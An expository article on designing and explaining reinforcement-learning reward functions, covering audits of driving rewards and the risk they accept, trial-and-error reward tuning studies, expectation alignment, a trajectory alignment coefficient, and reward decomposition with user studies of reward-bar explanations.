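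| 2. Preference order | A higher return for behaviour that people agree is worse | 7 of 9 rewards |
| 3. Risk tolerance | A return that favours driving at a risk people would refuse | 9 of 9 rewards |
| 4. Loopholes | Unwanted behaviour that earns extra reward | No catastrophic case, one milder one |
| 5. Missing attributes | An outcome people care about that has no term | 10 of 10 rewards |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms that count the same outcome | No count |
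| 7. Trial and error | A designer who adjusted the reward until the agent did well | 8 of the 8 papers whose researchers described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | A paper that omits the reward, discount factor, ending conditions or length of a step | 9 of 10 papers |

The shaping rewards encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, overtake, keep the wheel straight or avoid changing lanes. These usually go with good driving, but not always. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. One team that trained cars for a racing game noticed that the cars missed the best racing line, partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track. This was the milder loophole in the table. Only one other team among the eight acknowledged using shaping. Some kinds of shaping provably leave the best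 policy unchanged, but no team in this group claimed to have used one. Knox and colleagues considered terms in two further papers to be arguable cases of shaping.

The fifth check depends on a list of what matters in driving, and a different list would change the number of faults found. The paper's list has eight entries: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on the world outside. If the reward leaves out the passengers' experience, for example, the car isn't penalized for accelerating hard enough to make them sick.

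A reward function can include an attribute and still measure it badly. Knox and colleagues tried to write their own term for progress, and began with the fraction of the route completed. They then compared a taxi service that always drops its passengers exactly halfway with one that cancels half of its trips and completes the rest. Both average 50% progress, yet anybody who needs to get to work would choose the second. The delivery robot's owner would likewise prefer having half of the packages delivered to having all of them left halfway down the corridor.

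They suggest searching for loopholes by taking a recorded drive that contains unwanted behaviour, editing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and comparing the two returns. If the original has the higher return, the reward function encourages the behaviour. The classic case is an agent that drives in circles to collect the same progress reward repeatedly. They found nothing so blatant in the driving papers and suspect that trial and error had already removed it.

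Later work on driving only partly shows whether practice has changed. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) catalogues the reward terms used with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. These still include many hints about how to drive, such as penalties for jittery steering. They also include a small bonus for every time step without a collision, which a car could collect by staying parked. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) argues that the safety terms in earlier driving rewards are too simple for real traffic, and proposes a more detailed safety term. Neither work counts failures as the audit did, so they can't show whether the proportion of faulty rewards has fallen.

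### How much risk a reward accepts

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They assume everybody prefers the parked car. Nine of the ten reconstructed rewards contained enough information to calculate both returns, and seven of those nine gave the crashing car the higher return.

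The reward published with the CARLA simulator shows how this happens. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 per km/h of added speed, and it subtracts 2 when the car is fully in the opposite lane. It also subtracts 0.00002 times the collision damage, which on the auditors' reading runs from 0 to 1. Halfway along a one-kilometre route, a car that crashes at 60 km/h in the wrong lane and is wrecked has a return of 500 + 3 − 2, or about 501, while the parked car has 0. Total damage subtracts only as much as 0.02 millimetres of progress adds. The agent still has a reason to avoid crashing, because the car loses the progress reward for the remaining 500 metres, but that reason doesn't come from the collision term, which looks as if it represents safety.

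The third check turns the comparison into a probability. Suppose the delivery robot gets 10 for a successful delivery, 0 for standing still and −100 for a crash. If it succeeds with probability $p$ and crashes otherwise, the expected reward for setting out is $10p - 100(1-p)$. This is positive when $p$ is above 100/110, or about 91%, so the robot will set out with up to a 9% chance of crashing. An owner who would accept no more than one crash per thousand deliveries would need to set the penalty at 9,990.

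In general, the probability of success at which an agent has no preference between going and staying is

$$p = \frac{G_{\text{idle}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{crash}}},$$

where each $G$ is the return of that outcome. Knox and colleagues applied the formula to the two rewards that had passed the second check. One came from a study of crossing intersections with a poor view. It gives 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. Their estimates of the returns are 0.8 for success, −1 for standing still until time runs out, and −10.1 for a crash, so $p$ is 9.1/10.9, or 83.5%. The agent would accept a 16.5% chance of a crash. The time penalty accounts for much of this. If standing still cost nothing, the required chance of success would rise to about 93%, so a term meant to make the car prompt also made it less cautious.

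The other reward, from a system called LeTS-Drive that steers a car through crowds, has a collision penalty that grows with the square of the speed. The returns are −31.42 for success, −120 for standing still and about −2,342 for a crash, which gives a $p$ of 96.2%. (The appendix prints −515.71 for the crash, but the published formula gives −2,342, and only that figure produces the published probability.)

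These percentages apply to very short routes, so the audit converts them into distance per collision. At 96.2%, the car completes about 25 routes for every crash, plus half of the route on which it crashes. With 40-metre routes, that is one collision per 1.02 kilometres. The intersection reward allows one every 110 metres. Even the most cautious of the nine rewards would approve a policy that crashes about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver. The comparison is rough because the teenager's crash rate is itself an estimate based on police-reported collisions in ordinary traffic, while the simulated routes consist almost entirely of difficult moments. But a factor of 2,000 leaves a lot of room for error, and the remaining seven rewards were worse, although one of them was for the racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

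How the reward ranks a parked car matters even though the simulated car is there to drive, because the same numbers determine every choice between speed and safety along the way. Under the intersection reward, a crash subtracts 10 and forfeits the 1 for getting across, so an extra percentage point of collision risk lowers the expected reward by 0.11. A 2.2-second delay lowers it by the same amount, so the agent will take the extra risk whenever it saves more time than that.

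A better objection concerns learning. An untrained agent crashes constantly, so if every crash carries a realistic penalty, staying still scores better than driving, and the agent may learn not to move and never improve. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent gets better. With the second approach, the final penalty still reflects the owner's real tolerance for collisions. They also suggest setting all the weights in money, because some of the prices already exist. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at \$11.6 million, which makes avoiding a one-in-a-million risk of death worth \$11.60.

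*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives a reward of 25 for success, −10 for hitting another vehicle, and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Suppose only these amounts count, standing still scores 0, and every failed trip means hitting a pedestrian. Driving then has the higher expected reward as long as the chance of hitting a pedestrian is below 25/40, or 62.5%. Leaving the road also scores −15, so a car that must either leave the road or hit another vehicle scores better by hitting the vehicle. The paper is about a separate method for controlling rare but serious risks, so the whole system may be far more cautious than its reward suggests. In that case, an explanation based on the reward alone would misrepresent how the system treats pedestrians.

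### Tuning by trial and error

The seventh check showed that designers write a reward, train an agent, watch what it does, and change the weights until they like the result. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 24 practitioners about their most recent reward function, and 22 had worked this way. This can make explanations harder to trace to the owner's criteria, because a weight chosen this way may reflect what helped one algorithm learn rather than how much the owner cares about a criterion.

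The experiments use a small game in which an agent lives for 200 steps on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its score is the number of steps it spends without hunger. The designer sets four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Because the score is known, the experimenters can check any reward function against it, which they could not do for driving.

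First, they tested 5,196 reward functions by computer, training agents with different settings of the same learning algorithm and ranking the reward functions by the agents' scores. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orders agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Tau between rankings from different discount factors ranged from 0.04 to 0.12, so a reward function's rank under one discount factor was almost no help in predicting its rank under another. This is partly because changing the discount factor changes the task itself. With a discount factor of 0.8, food nine steps away is worth only 13% of its full value, so agents with different discount factors are not maximizing the same return.

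Changing the algorithm gave a similar result without that complication. Across 107 rewards written by people, tau between pairs of four common learning algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward led to an average cumulative score of 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another. In a repeat with 30 new runs, the gap was smaller but still large.

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people from four American research universities design rewards for the game. The group included 17 doctoral students, 7 advanced undergraduates, 5 master's students and a postdoctoral researcher, all of whom had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. Each had about an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and those whose agents finished in the top ten earned a bonus. Participants tried about four rewards each, and 93% tried more than one.

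Sixteen of the 30 participants submitted a reward that misstated the task. The experimenters checked each reward by calculating its best policy, so poor learning can't explain the failures. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the rewards produced the right behaviour, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. Distance matters because the agent can become thirsty on the way, and it can't eat while thirsty. On the smaller grid, an agent three steps from the food has about a 73% chance of arriving able to eat, while an agent nine steps away has about a 39% chance. At the longer distance, a slightly too high reward for standing by the water makes it better for the agent to stay there than to go for food.

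The most common mistake was to judge each situation on its own. Participants typically reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and being both was worst, and gave the other two situations rewards in between. One participant assigned 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty. That value is sensible for a single moment, but the agent adds up rewards over 200 steps, so its best policy was to stay at the water and keep drinking. Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them said aloud that a positive reward for this state would keep the agent at the water, yet still assigned it 0.5 in the submitted reward function.

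A designer could easily make the same mistake with the delivery robot. Suppose the designer thinks that driving along a public corridor is good behaviour and gives it 0.3 per second, plus 10 for the delivery. A robot that delivers after 20 seconds collects 16. A robot that drives up and down the corridor instead passes 16 after 54 seconds and can go on collecting, so the reward function favours never delivering, even though the designer's judgement of each second was reasonable.

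To see whether participants had tuned their rewards to one algorithm, the experimenters took the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layout. They retrained agents on all their rewards with three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68%), a discarded reward clearly beat the submitted one with at least one algorithm. One person discarded a reward that scored 138,092 and submitted one that scored 1,031. This criterion is generous, because a discarded reward had several chances to win and the submitted one may have been the best choice for the participant's own settings. The 68% therefore shows that the final rewards transferred poorly between algorithms, while the 53% is stronger evidence that the designers had misdescribed the task.

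Both figures come from participants, mostly students, who worked for an hour on a single game. An experienced engineer with months to work might do better, though she would also face a harder task and have no known score to check against. Booth and colleagues advise defining two reward functions, one to state the problem and one to help the agent learn. An explanation of the policy can then refer to the first.

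Researchers in health care describe the same habits. *medR* (2026) reports that designers mostly set rewards for choosing treatments by hand, that they choose the weights largely ad hoc, and that no guidelines exist. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) gives an example of a bad measurement, a reward for shorter hospital stays, which also rewards sending patients home too early. It recommends varying the reward definition as a main part of any study. If a small change produces a very different treatment policy, the specification has a problem, and researchers should not simply pick the version they like best. It also advises against representing an absolute medical prohibition only as a large penalty, because a large enough benefit elsewhere can outweigh any finite penalty. These are expert assessments, not counts of faulty rewards, so they don't show how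 often clinical rewards fail compared with those for driving.

Some designers now use a language model for part of the work. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) prompts a model to divide the desired behaviour in a racing game into named components, describe each one and write its code. The final reward is a weighted sum of these components. The names and descriptions make the reward easier to read than a table of numbers, but somebody or something still has to choose the weights.

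### When the owner has the wrong picture of the task

Booth and colleagues could call a reward wrong because they were working with a game and knew the right score. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) argue in *Expectation Alignment* that a task owner need not have a "true" reward with which to compare the one she writes. In their account, she starts with expectations about behaviour and writes a reward that she believes will meet them. The reward is misspecified if some policy that is optimal for it in the real environment breaks at least one of those expectations.

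Each expectation can be stated as a constraint on how often the agent visits a set of states, with later visits discounted. "Never enter the server room" sets that frequency to zero, and "reach the meeting room" requires it to be above zero. A task owner judges her reward function by imagining what the agent would do in the environment she pictures. Suppose she believes the delivery robot can't open office doors, so she sets no penalty for entering offices. If the building has since installed automatic doors, the robot will drive through them. The reward function is faulty because she was wrong about the doors, even though she knew what she wanted and got the arithmetic right.

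One argument against the idea of a true reward uses an agent with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor has mistaken each switch for the other, so any reward that looks right to her makes the agent press the unsafe one. No reward is correct both under her beliefs and in reality, although her expectation that the agent should end up safe is the same in both.

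The example works only because the reward depends on which switch the agent presses. In the paper's notation, a reward depends on the state and the action, and the agent can't act once it reaches an end state. A reward of the form $R(s,a,s')$ could be given for reaching the safe state by either switch, and would be correct in both versions. This supports the advice to reward outcomes rather than methods, and suggests that a shared reward may exist more often than the example implies. In the automatic doors case, the owner could add a penalty for entering offices, but she would have to think of it, and comparing her reward with an ideal one doesn't help her do that.

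Mechergui and Sreedharan propose to recover her expectations from the reward she wrote and her picture of the environment.

1. Find the policies that are optimal for her reward in the environment as she pictures it.
2. List the places that none of these policies visits, since she may want the robot to avoid them, and the places that all of them visit, since she may want it to go there.
3. In the real environment, look for a policy that stays out of every place on the first list and visits every place on the second. If there is one, use it.
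4. If there isn't, ask her about the places that cause the conflict ("do I need to avoid this one?"), correct the lists, and try again.

The lists are deliberately too long. If the owner expects the robot to take the corridor, the first list contains the offices, the kitchen and the loading bay, though she may not object to the kitchen. The robot asks about the kitchen only if it can't complete the delivery without going somewhere on the list. The method finds the policies and the conflicts by linear programming, and stops when it has found a suitable policy or shown that none exists.

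The tests used five kinds of grid world with up to 144 squares. In each, the user's map differed from the real one, for example in where obstacles were or whether there was a moving walkway. The average number of questions ranged from 1.4 to about 14, and even the largest grids took less than four minutes. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which treats the written reward as evidence about a true one, was much faster, but its policies broke between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. A third method, which also relies on questions, solved none of the problems within 30 minutes.

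The new method violated no expectations, but its assumptions guarantee this result. It was given the user's mistaken map as an input, and a program that knew the correct answers stood in for the user. It was also the only method that could ask questions among those that finished, so the comparison mainly shows that asking helps. It remains unknown whether real owners would answer 14 such questions correctly, and how a designer would find out what owners wrongly believe about a building.

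### Scoring a reward against a ranking

An owner who can't state a true reward may still be able to say which of two deliveries she prefers. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use such judgements to measure how well a reward matches a person's preferences. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient applies a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties. A person ranks several courses of behaviour, or gambles between them, the reward ranks the same items by expected return, and the coefficient compares the two orders pair by pair:

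$$\sigma_{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and $Q$ is the number in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

The example has four items: a car that arrives safely (return 10), a parked car (0), a car that crashes (−50), and a gamble with a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing. The gamble's expected return is 9 − 5 = 4, so the reward ranks it above the parked car, whereas a sensible person would rank it below. The reward and the person agree on the other five of the six pairs, with no ties, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

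If the designer raises the crash penalty to 90, the gamble ties with the parked car and the coefficient is 0.91. At 100, the gamble falls below the parked car and the coefficient reaches 1. The returns are then the same as in the delivery robot's case above, where the agent would accept a 9% chance of a crash. This doesn't show up in the ranking because its only gamble has a 10% chance of a crash. Adding a gamble with a 1% chance, which the person also places below the parked car, reduces the coefficient to 0.8. So a perfect score shows only that the reward agrees with the person on the items in the ranking. The coefficient also treats all reversals alike, and would fall just as far if the reward swapped two routes that the person could hardly tell apart.

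Unlike some earlier measures, the coefficient doesn't require a true reward for comparison, and the designer can calculate it without training an agent on the reward being tested. Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking courses of behaviour that clearly differ. In the food-and-water game, coefficients based on 12 courses of behaviour correlated closely with those based on 1,200, though a real building may need more than 12.

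Eleven practitioners took part in a test of the coefficient's usefulness, playing engineers working for an expert. They saw the expert's ranking of 12 recorded games and then repeatedly chose the better of two reward functions. They did this with the rewards alone, with the coefficient added, and with both the coefficient and a diagram of the rankings. With the rewards alone, they picked the reward function that trained better agents 65% of the time, and more than half of them did no better than chance. They succeeded 93% of the time with the coefficient and 95% with the diagram as well. They also rated the work as less demanding and tended to finish faster, but the differences in time were not statistically significant, and the measured times excluded producing the ranking.

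Eleven people can be enough to detect an effect this large, because each of them worked under all three conditions and the comparison doesn't depend on differences between people. The study therefore gives reasonable evidence that the coefficient helps practitioners choose between two given rewards in this game, but it doesn't show how large the benefit would be elsewhere. The experimenters also generated the ranking from the game's own score instead of asking a real expert, and used the same score to decide which reward was better, so the advice participants received was bound to be relevant. The study did not test what happens when a real task owner ranks carelessly or contradicts herself.

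It also did not test the harder task of writing a reward. In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), participants tuned reward functions for a landing task. Those who could see the coefficient reported less effort and frustration, and agents trained on their rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the others. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the real improvement could be much smaller or larger than the 43 points measured.

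## Explaining one choice by the parts of the reward

Most of the reward functions described so far are sums of terms, but the agent usually receives only the total, so its Q-values also combine the terms. With reward decomposition, the agent learns a separate Q-value for each term. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) showed how to learn these values correctly and use them to explain single choices.

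### One Q-value for each component

The designer first splits the reward into named components, such as time, collisions and intrusion. At each step the agent receives one number $R_c(s,a)$ for each component $c$. It still maximizes their sum, so the task stays the same, and the Q-values add up just as the rewards do:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_c R_c(s,a), \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c^\pi(s,a).$$

Here $Q_c^\pi(s,a)$ is a Q-value that counts only the rewards from component $c$. The policy is the same for every component.

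At the junction in the earlier example, the corridor's Q-value was 3 higher than the office door's. With three reward components, that difference might break down as follows.

| Component | Corridor | Office door | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | −14 | −10 | −4 |
| Collisions | −2 | −3 | +1 |
| Intrusion | 0 | −6 | +6 |
| Total | −16 | −19 | +3 |

The corridor is slower, slightly safer and much less intrusive. Without the intrusion component, the office door would score 3 higher than the corridor, so the explanation "this route avoids private offices" gives a reason that changed the robot's choice.

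The designer can also keep the weights outside the component values, as in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022). The total is then $\sum_i w_i Q_i^\pi(s,a)$, which an engineer can recalculate for other weights without retraining. At the junction, halving the weight on intrusion reduces the intrusion difference between the two actions from 6 to 3, and the actions tie. The owner can therefore estimate how much the weight would have to change to alter the robot's choice. The estimate is approximate because the component values describe the robot's current policy, and with a different weight the robot would also act differently later in the journey.

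### Learning the component values

In ordinary Q-learning, after each step the agent moves its estimate of the action's value towards the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. When the reward has several components, the designer has to decide what "best" means, because the quickest next action may not be the least intrusive one.

The Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) picks the best next action separately for each component. Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it with this update, where the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each estimate moves:

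$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\big[r_c + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_c(s',a')\big].$$

Juozapaitis and colleagues' method, decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ), first finds the next action with the highest total and then uses that action for every component:

$$a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s',a'), \qquad Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\big[r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^+)\big].$$

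Suppose the robot's next state is the junction in the table. The corridor has the higher total, so drQ uses the corridor's values of −14, −2 and 0, for a total of −16. HRA uses the office door's −10 for time but the corridor's −2 and 0 for collisions and intrusion, for a total of −12. No route achieves −12, since it would have to be as quick as the office route and as unintrusive as the corridor. Each HRA value is correct for an agent that pursues only that component, but the robot pursues all three together, so HRA's values describe policies that it doesn't follow.

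Van Seijen and colleagues acknowledge that the summed values are "generally not consistent" with the best policy. They wanted faster learning, not explanations. In one of their tests, an agent had to collect five fruits scattered over ten possible locations on a grid. With one component per location, HRA learned considerably better than a standard method using the same network. The best version in that test learned each component's value for an agent moving at random, rather than one taking the best next action for that component. These values do add up correctly, but they describe an agent wandering aimlessly.

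The mismatch matters more for explanation. Juozapaitis and colleagues compared the methods in Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs (−10), gold bars (+10), a monster and two treasures (+1 and +15). Reaching a cliff, the monster or a treasure ends the episode. (The paper gives two penalties for the monster, but the difference doesn't matter here.) Agents trained with drQ learned the best policy. The HRA agent walked to the cell directly below a treasure, turned right into the wall and stayed there until the episode ended.

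The component values show why. Suppose the treasure is the one worth 15. Going up collects it and ends the episode, for a total value of 15. If the agent bumps into the wall instead, it can still go up on the next step, so with the paper's discount factor of 0.99 the treasure component is worth 14.85. The gold component includes gold that the agent could go back for. If that gold adds more than 0.15, bumping into the wall has a higher total value than going up. The comparison is the same on the next step, so the agent bumps into the wall again and collects neither the treasure nor the gold. An explanation of its choice would say that it expected gold.

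Cliffworld is small enough to calculate the true component values of any policy exactly. The drQ values ended up almost identical to the true ones, while HRA's remained far off. Juozapaitis and colleagues also prove that when the agent stores drQ's component values in a table, they converge to those of the best policy, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rate shrinks in the usual way. The usual proof for Q-learning doesn't apply directly, because each component's update depends on all the others through $a^+$, but they show that it does apply after a finite number of updates. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, which most practical agents use, although the network version of drQ also came close to the true values in Cliffworld.

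A third method, drSARSA, learns its values using the next action the agent actually takes during training. Agents take some random actions while they learn, to discover what works, so the values include the consequences of random moves that usually stop after training. Reducing the randomness during training doesn't fully solve this, because the agent needs to try inferior actions to learn accurate values for them, and an explanation compares the chosen action with these alternatives.

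Learning several values is harder than learning one, which could make the agent worse at its task. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by adding decomposition to soft actor-critic, a common algorithm for tasks with continuous actions such as steering. Across eight simulated tasks, a straightforward version did clearly worse than the original algorithm. After they changed how the algorithm corrects overestimates and how it balances learning across the components, the decomposed version did slightly better overall than the original on the same simulated tasks.

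### From component values to reasons

To explain why an agent prefers action $a_1$ to action $a_2$, Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract their component values:

$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2).$$

The resulting list is called a reward difference explanation. Positive entries are reasons for the agent's choice, and negative entries are reasons against it. The last column of the junction table is an example.

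Such a list is hard to read when a reward has ten or fifteen components, so they also define a minimal sufficient explanation. It contains the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages, and enough of the disadvantages to show why each of those advantages is needed.

Suppose furniture clutters the corridor one morning and the robot goes through the offices instead. The office door's values minus the corridor's are +4 for time, +3 for collisions, +1 for battery use, −5 for intrusion and −1 for waiting (people having to stand aside for the robot). These differences add up to +2, so the robot prefers the offices. Finding the minimal sufficient explanation takes four steps.

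1. Add up the disadvantages. Intrusion and waiting come to 5 + 1 = 6.
2. Take the advantages from the largest down until their sum exceeds 6. Time alone gives 4, which isn't enough. Time and collisions give 7, which is.
3. Leave out the smallest of the selected advantages. Without collisions, 7 − 3 = 4 remains.
4. Take the disadvantages from the largest down until their sum exceeds 4. Intrusion alone gives 5, so it shows that the robot needed both advantages.

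The robot could then explain that it went through the offices because this saves time and avoids collisions, which together outweigh the greater intrusion. It would not need to mention battery use or waiting. When an action is better on every component, Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both lists empty, because there is no trade-off to explain.

Khan, Poupart and Black introduced the idea of a shortest sufficient reason in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2009). They write a policy's value as a sum of terms, each of which is the reward in a certain kind of situation multiplied by how often the agent can expect to be in it. Their explanation contains the fewest terms needed to prove that the chosen action is better than every alternative, even if every omitted term had the worst possible reward. They applied this method to a system that advises students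 on courses and one that guides people with dementia through washing their hands. All 182 explanations of course advice needed one or two of four possible terms, while those for handwashing needed between two and six of nineteen.

Juozapaitis and colleagues replace the worst-case assumption with the values the agent has learned, which generally makes their explanations shorter. They also include the disadvantages, which Khan and colleagues don't show to the user. This helps task owners. An owner who hears only that the office route is quick and safe may not realize that the robot also counted a large intrusion against it and took it anyway.

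Both forms of explanation depend on how the designer divides the reward into components. Suppose the designer splits time into two components, one for each half of the journey, with a difference of +2 each. The robot's behaviour doesn't change, but it now takes three advantages to outweigh the disadvantages (3 + 2 + 2 = 7). Without the smallest, the advantages total 5, which intrusion equals but doesn't exceed, so the explanation must also include waiting and has five reasons instead of three. If the designer instead combines time and intrusion into one component named "route", with a difference of −1, collisions alone outweigh the disadvantages. The explanation then no longer mentions intrusion, the largest objection to the robot's choice, although every number the robot acts on is the same.

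The differences also compare single actions, not whole routes. They measure the effect of taking the corridor door once and then returning to the robot's own policy. If that policy would turn the robot around at the next opportunity, the differences may be small even though driving the full length of the corridor would be much worse. To compare two whole routes, an owner needs an explanation of the plan.

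### When hints outweigh the owner's criteria

Juozapaitis and colleagues also trained agents on Lunar Lander, where a simulated spacecraft must land on a pad. The part of the reward that might be called the owner's consists of 100 points for a safe landing, −100 for a crash and penalties for using fuel. The standard version adds shaping rewards for staying upright, touching the ground with the legs, approaching the pad and moving slowly. The drQ agent learned to land reliably.

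They found that the agent's choices depended almost entirely on the shaping rewards. In one state near the pad, the agent chose between firing its main engine and doing nothing. The minimal sufficient explanation for its choice consisted mainly of velocity and distance to the pad, not the danger of crashing, which one would expect to matter most there. They report that this was generally true at other points, but they illustrate it with only one state and give no count.

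The explanation may be accurate and still not give the owner a reason she recognizes. Suppose the delivery robot has the shaping reward for getting closer to its destination, and the explanation for a trip through the offices is that closeness outweighed intrusion. The owner might guess that closeness stands for speed, but she can't tell how many seconds a metre is worth, so she can't judge whether she would have made the same trade-off. The designer can mark each component as either a criterion or a hint. Closeness would be marked as a hint, so the owner would know that this explanation traces back to a decision by the designer.

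But she should not conclude that the hint changed the robot's behaviour, because even shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged can have large components. The size of a component can mislead in other ways too. If the robot gets a large reward for delivering the package and every route delivers it, "delivery" may be the largest component for every action without favouring any of them.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose a measure called influence, which compares the action the agent prefers with the one it would prefer if a component were dropped from the sum. With the five differences above, dropping either time or collisions would make the robot take the corridor, but dropping any of the other three would not. Their practical version keeps the existing component values instead of retraining the agent without the component, so it shows which components determine the current choice, not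 what policy the agent would have learned under a different reward.

Component values also help engineers find faults in the learning. Juozapaitis and colleagues noticed that their HRA lander had learned huge positive values for components that contain only penalties, such as velocity. Correct values for these components cannot be positive. They traced the error to the optimizer, which produced small positive errors early in training that later updates amplified. This would have been hard to see in a single combined Q-value. A designer can run the same check on any agent by comparing the sign of each component value with the signs of the rewards that component can contain.

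### What people learn from the bars

Between 2019 and 2023, researchers tested whether people without AI expertise understand agents better when they can see component values, usually as a bar chart. The first large study was *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, in which 124 participants from Oregon State University watched an agent play a simple strategy game. None studied computer science or had taken a course on AI. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack one of four objects on the map.

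One group saw only the game. A second group also saw reward bars, a third saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect a value, and a fourth saw both. At the end, each participant described in writing how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. The group with both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than the group with neither (p = 0.005), but the groups with only one kind did not. When the researchers combined the two groups with reward bars and compared them with the two without, the bars made a significant difference (p = 0.012). This is reasonable evidence that the bars help, but weaker evidence that they are enough on their own.

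The bars did less to help people predict what the agent would do next. Before each explanation, participants guessed the agent's next target, and their accuracy varied greatly across situations without improving over time. At one decision point, everyone in the group that saw only reward bars guessed wrong, apparently because the choice depended on how much the agent attended to its own health, which the bars didn't show. At three others, the group with both kinds of explanation did worst and the group with neither did best. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

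The study also revealed a fault in the agent's values. The agent had learned with the decomposed version of SARSA, and its bars showed large expected losses from damaging friendly units, even for attacks on enemies. These losses came from random attacks during training. After training, the agent seemed never to attack a friendly unit when it had another option. Only eight participants noticed that the expected losses were too large, and all eight had seen the reward bars. An owner could misread the delivery robot's bars in the same way. If its collision values include bumps from random moves that it no longer makes, they overstate the danger of every route, possibly by more for some routes than for others.

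In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked online participants to identify an agent's priorities. After screening, 127 people judged agents driving on a motorway and 159 judged agents playing Pacman. For each pair of reward components, such as driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane, participants decided which one the agent prioritized, or whether it prioritized neither. Some participants saw reward bars, while others saw only short videos. The researchers selected the moments to show either by the importance of the agent's choice or at random, and random selection showed common situations more often.

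Reward bars improved accuracy in both settings, more clearly in Pacman (p < 0.001 in each comparison with videos alone). Choosing important moments helped only in Pacman, and only when no bars were shown. People who saw bars were not noticeably more confident or satisfied than the others.

However, the task suited the bars unusually well, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge. In Pacman, the weights in the reward didn't directly reveal an agent's priorities. An agent with equal weights concentrated on ordinary pills, which earn the fewest points each, because there are so many of them. The researchers therefore determined the correct answers by watching each agent play and looking at its Q-values, which the bars also displayed. Participants in the Pacman study saw bars only for the action the agent chose, so they could see which component was largest but not which one distinguished that action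 from the alternatives.

Septon and colleagues trained their agents with HRA and describe the component values as faithful to the agent's decision-making. They are faithful in that the agent adds up exactly these values to choose an action, but, as Cliffworld showed, they do not correctly forecast what will happen under the agent's policy. The study therefore supports the claim that people can recover an agent's priorities from its component values, but not that people can use those values to learn what the agent will achieve. The motorway agents also received −3 for crashing, but their three components covered only changing lanes, speeding up and keeping right, so an owner would have found no bar showing how the agent weighed safety.

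Showing what actually happens can supplement a forecast. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, made videos that compare the agent's chosen action with its second choice. In each video, one car takes the chosen action and another takes the alternative, then both follow the agent's policy for a few steps. Participants again judged which reward component an agent prioritised, and the motorway agents were similar, with the same kind of separate component values.

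| What participants saw | Correct, 115 people in separate groups | Correct, 49 people who saw all three explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Summary without an explanation | 31% | not tested |
| Outcome videos | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Both | 64% | 63% |

With bars alone or videos alone, participants answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, and the difference between the two was not significant. With both, they did significantly better than with either alone. Practice may have contributed in the second experiment, where everybody saw the combination last, but the first experiment did not have this problem and produced almost the same result. Even so, 53% of the participants in the second experiment ranked the combination as the worst explanation, and 57% ranked the videos as the best. Asking owners which explanation they prefer is therefore a poor way to learn which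 one informs them best.

Amitai and colleagues also found it limiting to compare single actions. When they selected moments by the gap between Q-values, the agent usually returned to its original path after one different action, so the two videos looked almost identical. They had to select moments by the outcome several steps later instead.

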